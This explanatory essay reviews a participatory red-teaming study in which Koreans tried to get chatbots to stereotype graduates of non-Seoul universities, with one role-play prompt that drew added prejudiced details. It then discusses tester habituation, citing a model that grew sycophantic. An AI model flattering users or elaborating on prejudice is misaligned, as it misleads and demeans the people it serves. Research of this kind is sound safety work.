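Some harms are easier to recognise for people who have experienced them. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked 20 South Koreans to test chatbots for prejudice against students and graduates of universities outside Seoul. Koreans call these universities by the derogatory name *jibangdae*, and people who attended them often face discrimination in hiring and even dating. Outsiders may overlook the prejudice because it looks like a fair judgment of merit.

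After 20 minutes of training, each participant spent 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, produce harmful stereotypes. They filled in psychological questionnaires before and after, then took a break with a guided meditation and gave an interview. They made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 ambiguous.

Participants based many of the prompts on their own lives. One participant, a private tutor, had heard that parents in wealthy areas wanted only tutors from prestigious universities, and asked the chatbot to imagine such a parent gossiping after an interview. The chatbot added details that weren't in the prompt, such as that the tutor looked shabby and lacked confidence. Since the prompt had asked for discriminatory remarks, the reply shows that the chatbot would elaborate on a prejudice when asked, but it doesn't show that the chatbot would produce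 one unprompted for a student who wanted career advice.

Participants also used their unease to decide what to ask next. When a reply gave them the same feeling as a real experience of discrimination, they asked more about that point. Unease was more useful here than in a single rating because participants could follow it up and see from the next few replies whether they had found a problem.

The testers did not treat discomfort as proof of harm. Some forced themselves to mark replies as safe when the chatbot presented statistics or a logical argument, even though the replies upset them. One said that the chatbot's factual manner "left me feeling helpless and full of despair", a reaction that may itself be a psychosocial harm.

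The session sharply increased participants' distress, with a standardised effect of 1.08 (researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large), and negative emotions rose almost as much. Participants became more conscious of stigma and thought less of their group's standing, though their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five of the 20 because of their reactions. One participant said "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me", because the chatbot had learned from what so many people had written.

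Some participants felt proud when their attack on the chatbot succeeded but hurt by its reply, while some who failed were relieved that the chatbot had defended them. Yet 14 of the 20 wanted more than the 45 minutes allowed, and most said they would take part again. Many felt that they were protecting other people like themselves.

Kim and colleagues had no comparison group of outsiders, so the study can't show that the participants found more than other testers would have. It also can't show how much of the participants' distress came from seeing their own group insulted, because any hateful text might have upset them. The researchers didn't follow participants over time, so nobody knows how long the effects lasted.

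The precautions also affected who took part. A counselling psychologist helped design the safeguards, participants could stop at any time on full pay, and the researchers excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma. Excluding them was right, but they might have reacted most strongly to the replies. A developer that screens testers this way should account for the fact that the people it excludes can still use the chatbot at home.

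Kim and colleagues suggest counting safe replies as successes too, so that testers aren't rewarded only when a chatbot insults them. This could also make the results more accurate, because a tester who succeeds only by finding harm has a reason to log borderline replies as harmful, which would add false warnings.

### Getting used to it

Long exposure can make testers, like content moderators, less sensitive or more sensitive, so they may miss problems or raise more false warnings. Either change may take time to appear. In the Korean study, some participants found the chatbot's bluntness funny at first but grew more upset as its replies became more realistic.

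Testers can also get used to a model. The Model Behavior team noticed that HH was too flattering, but they had spent the previous month with GG, which was already sycophantic, so they may have been reacting to the increase in flattery. If OpenAI had made the same change in five small steps, each version might have felt normal to people who had just been using the one before.

A developer could test for this by asking experienced staff and newcomers to compare the latest version with one from a year earlier, without telling them which is which. If only the newcomers find the latest version strange, the experienced testers have probably adapted to it. The log could also show whether people report less unease the longer they do the job, and whether the warnings they still give become more accurate.
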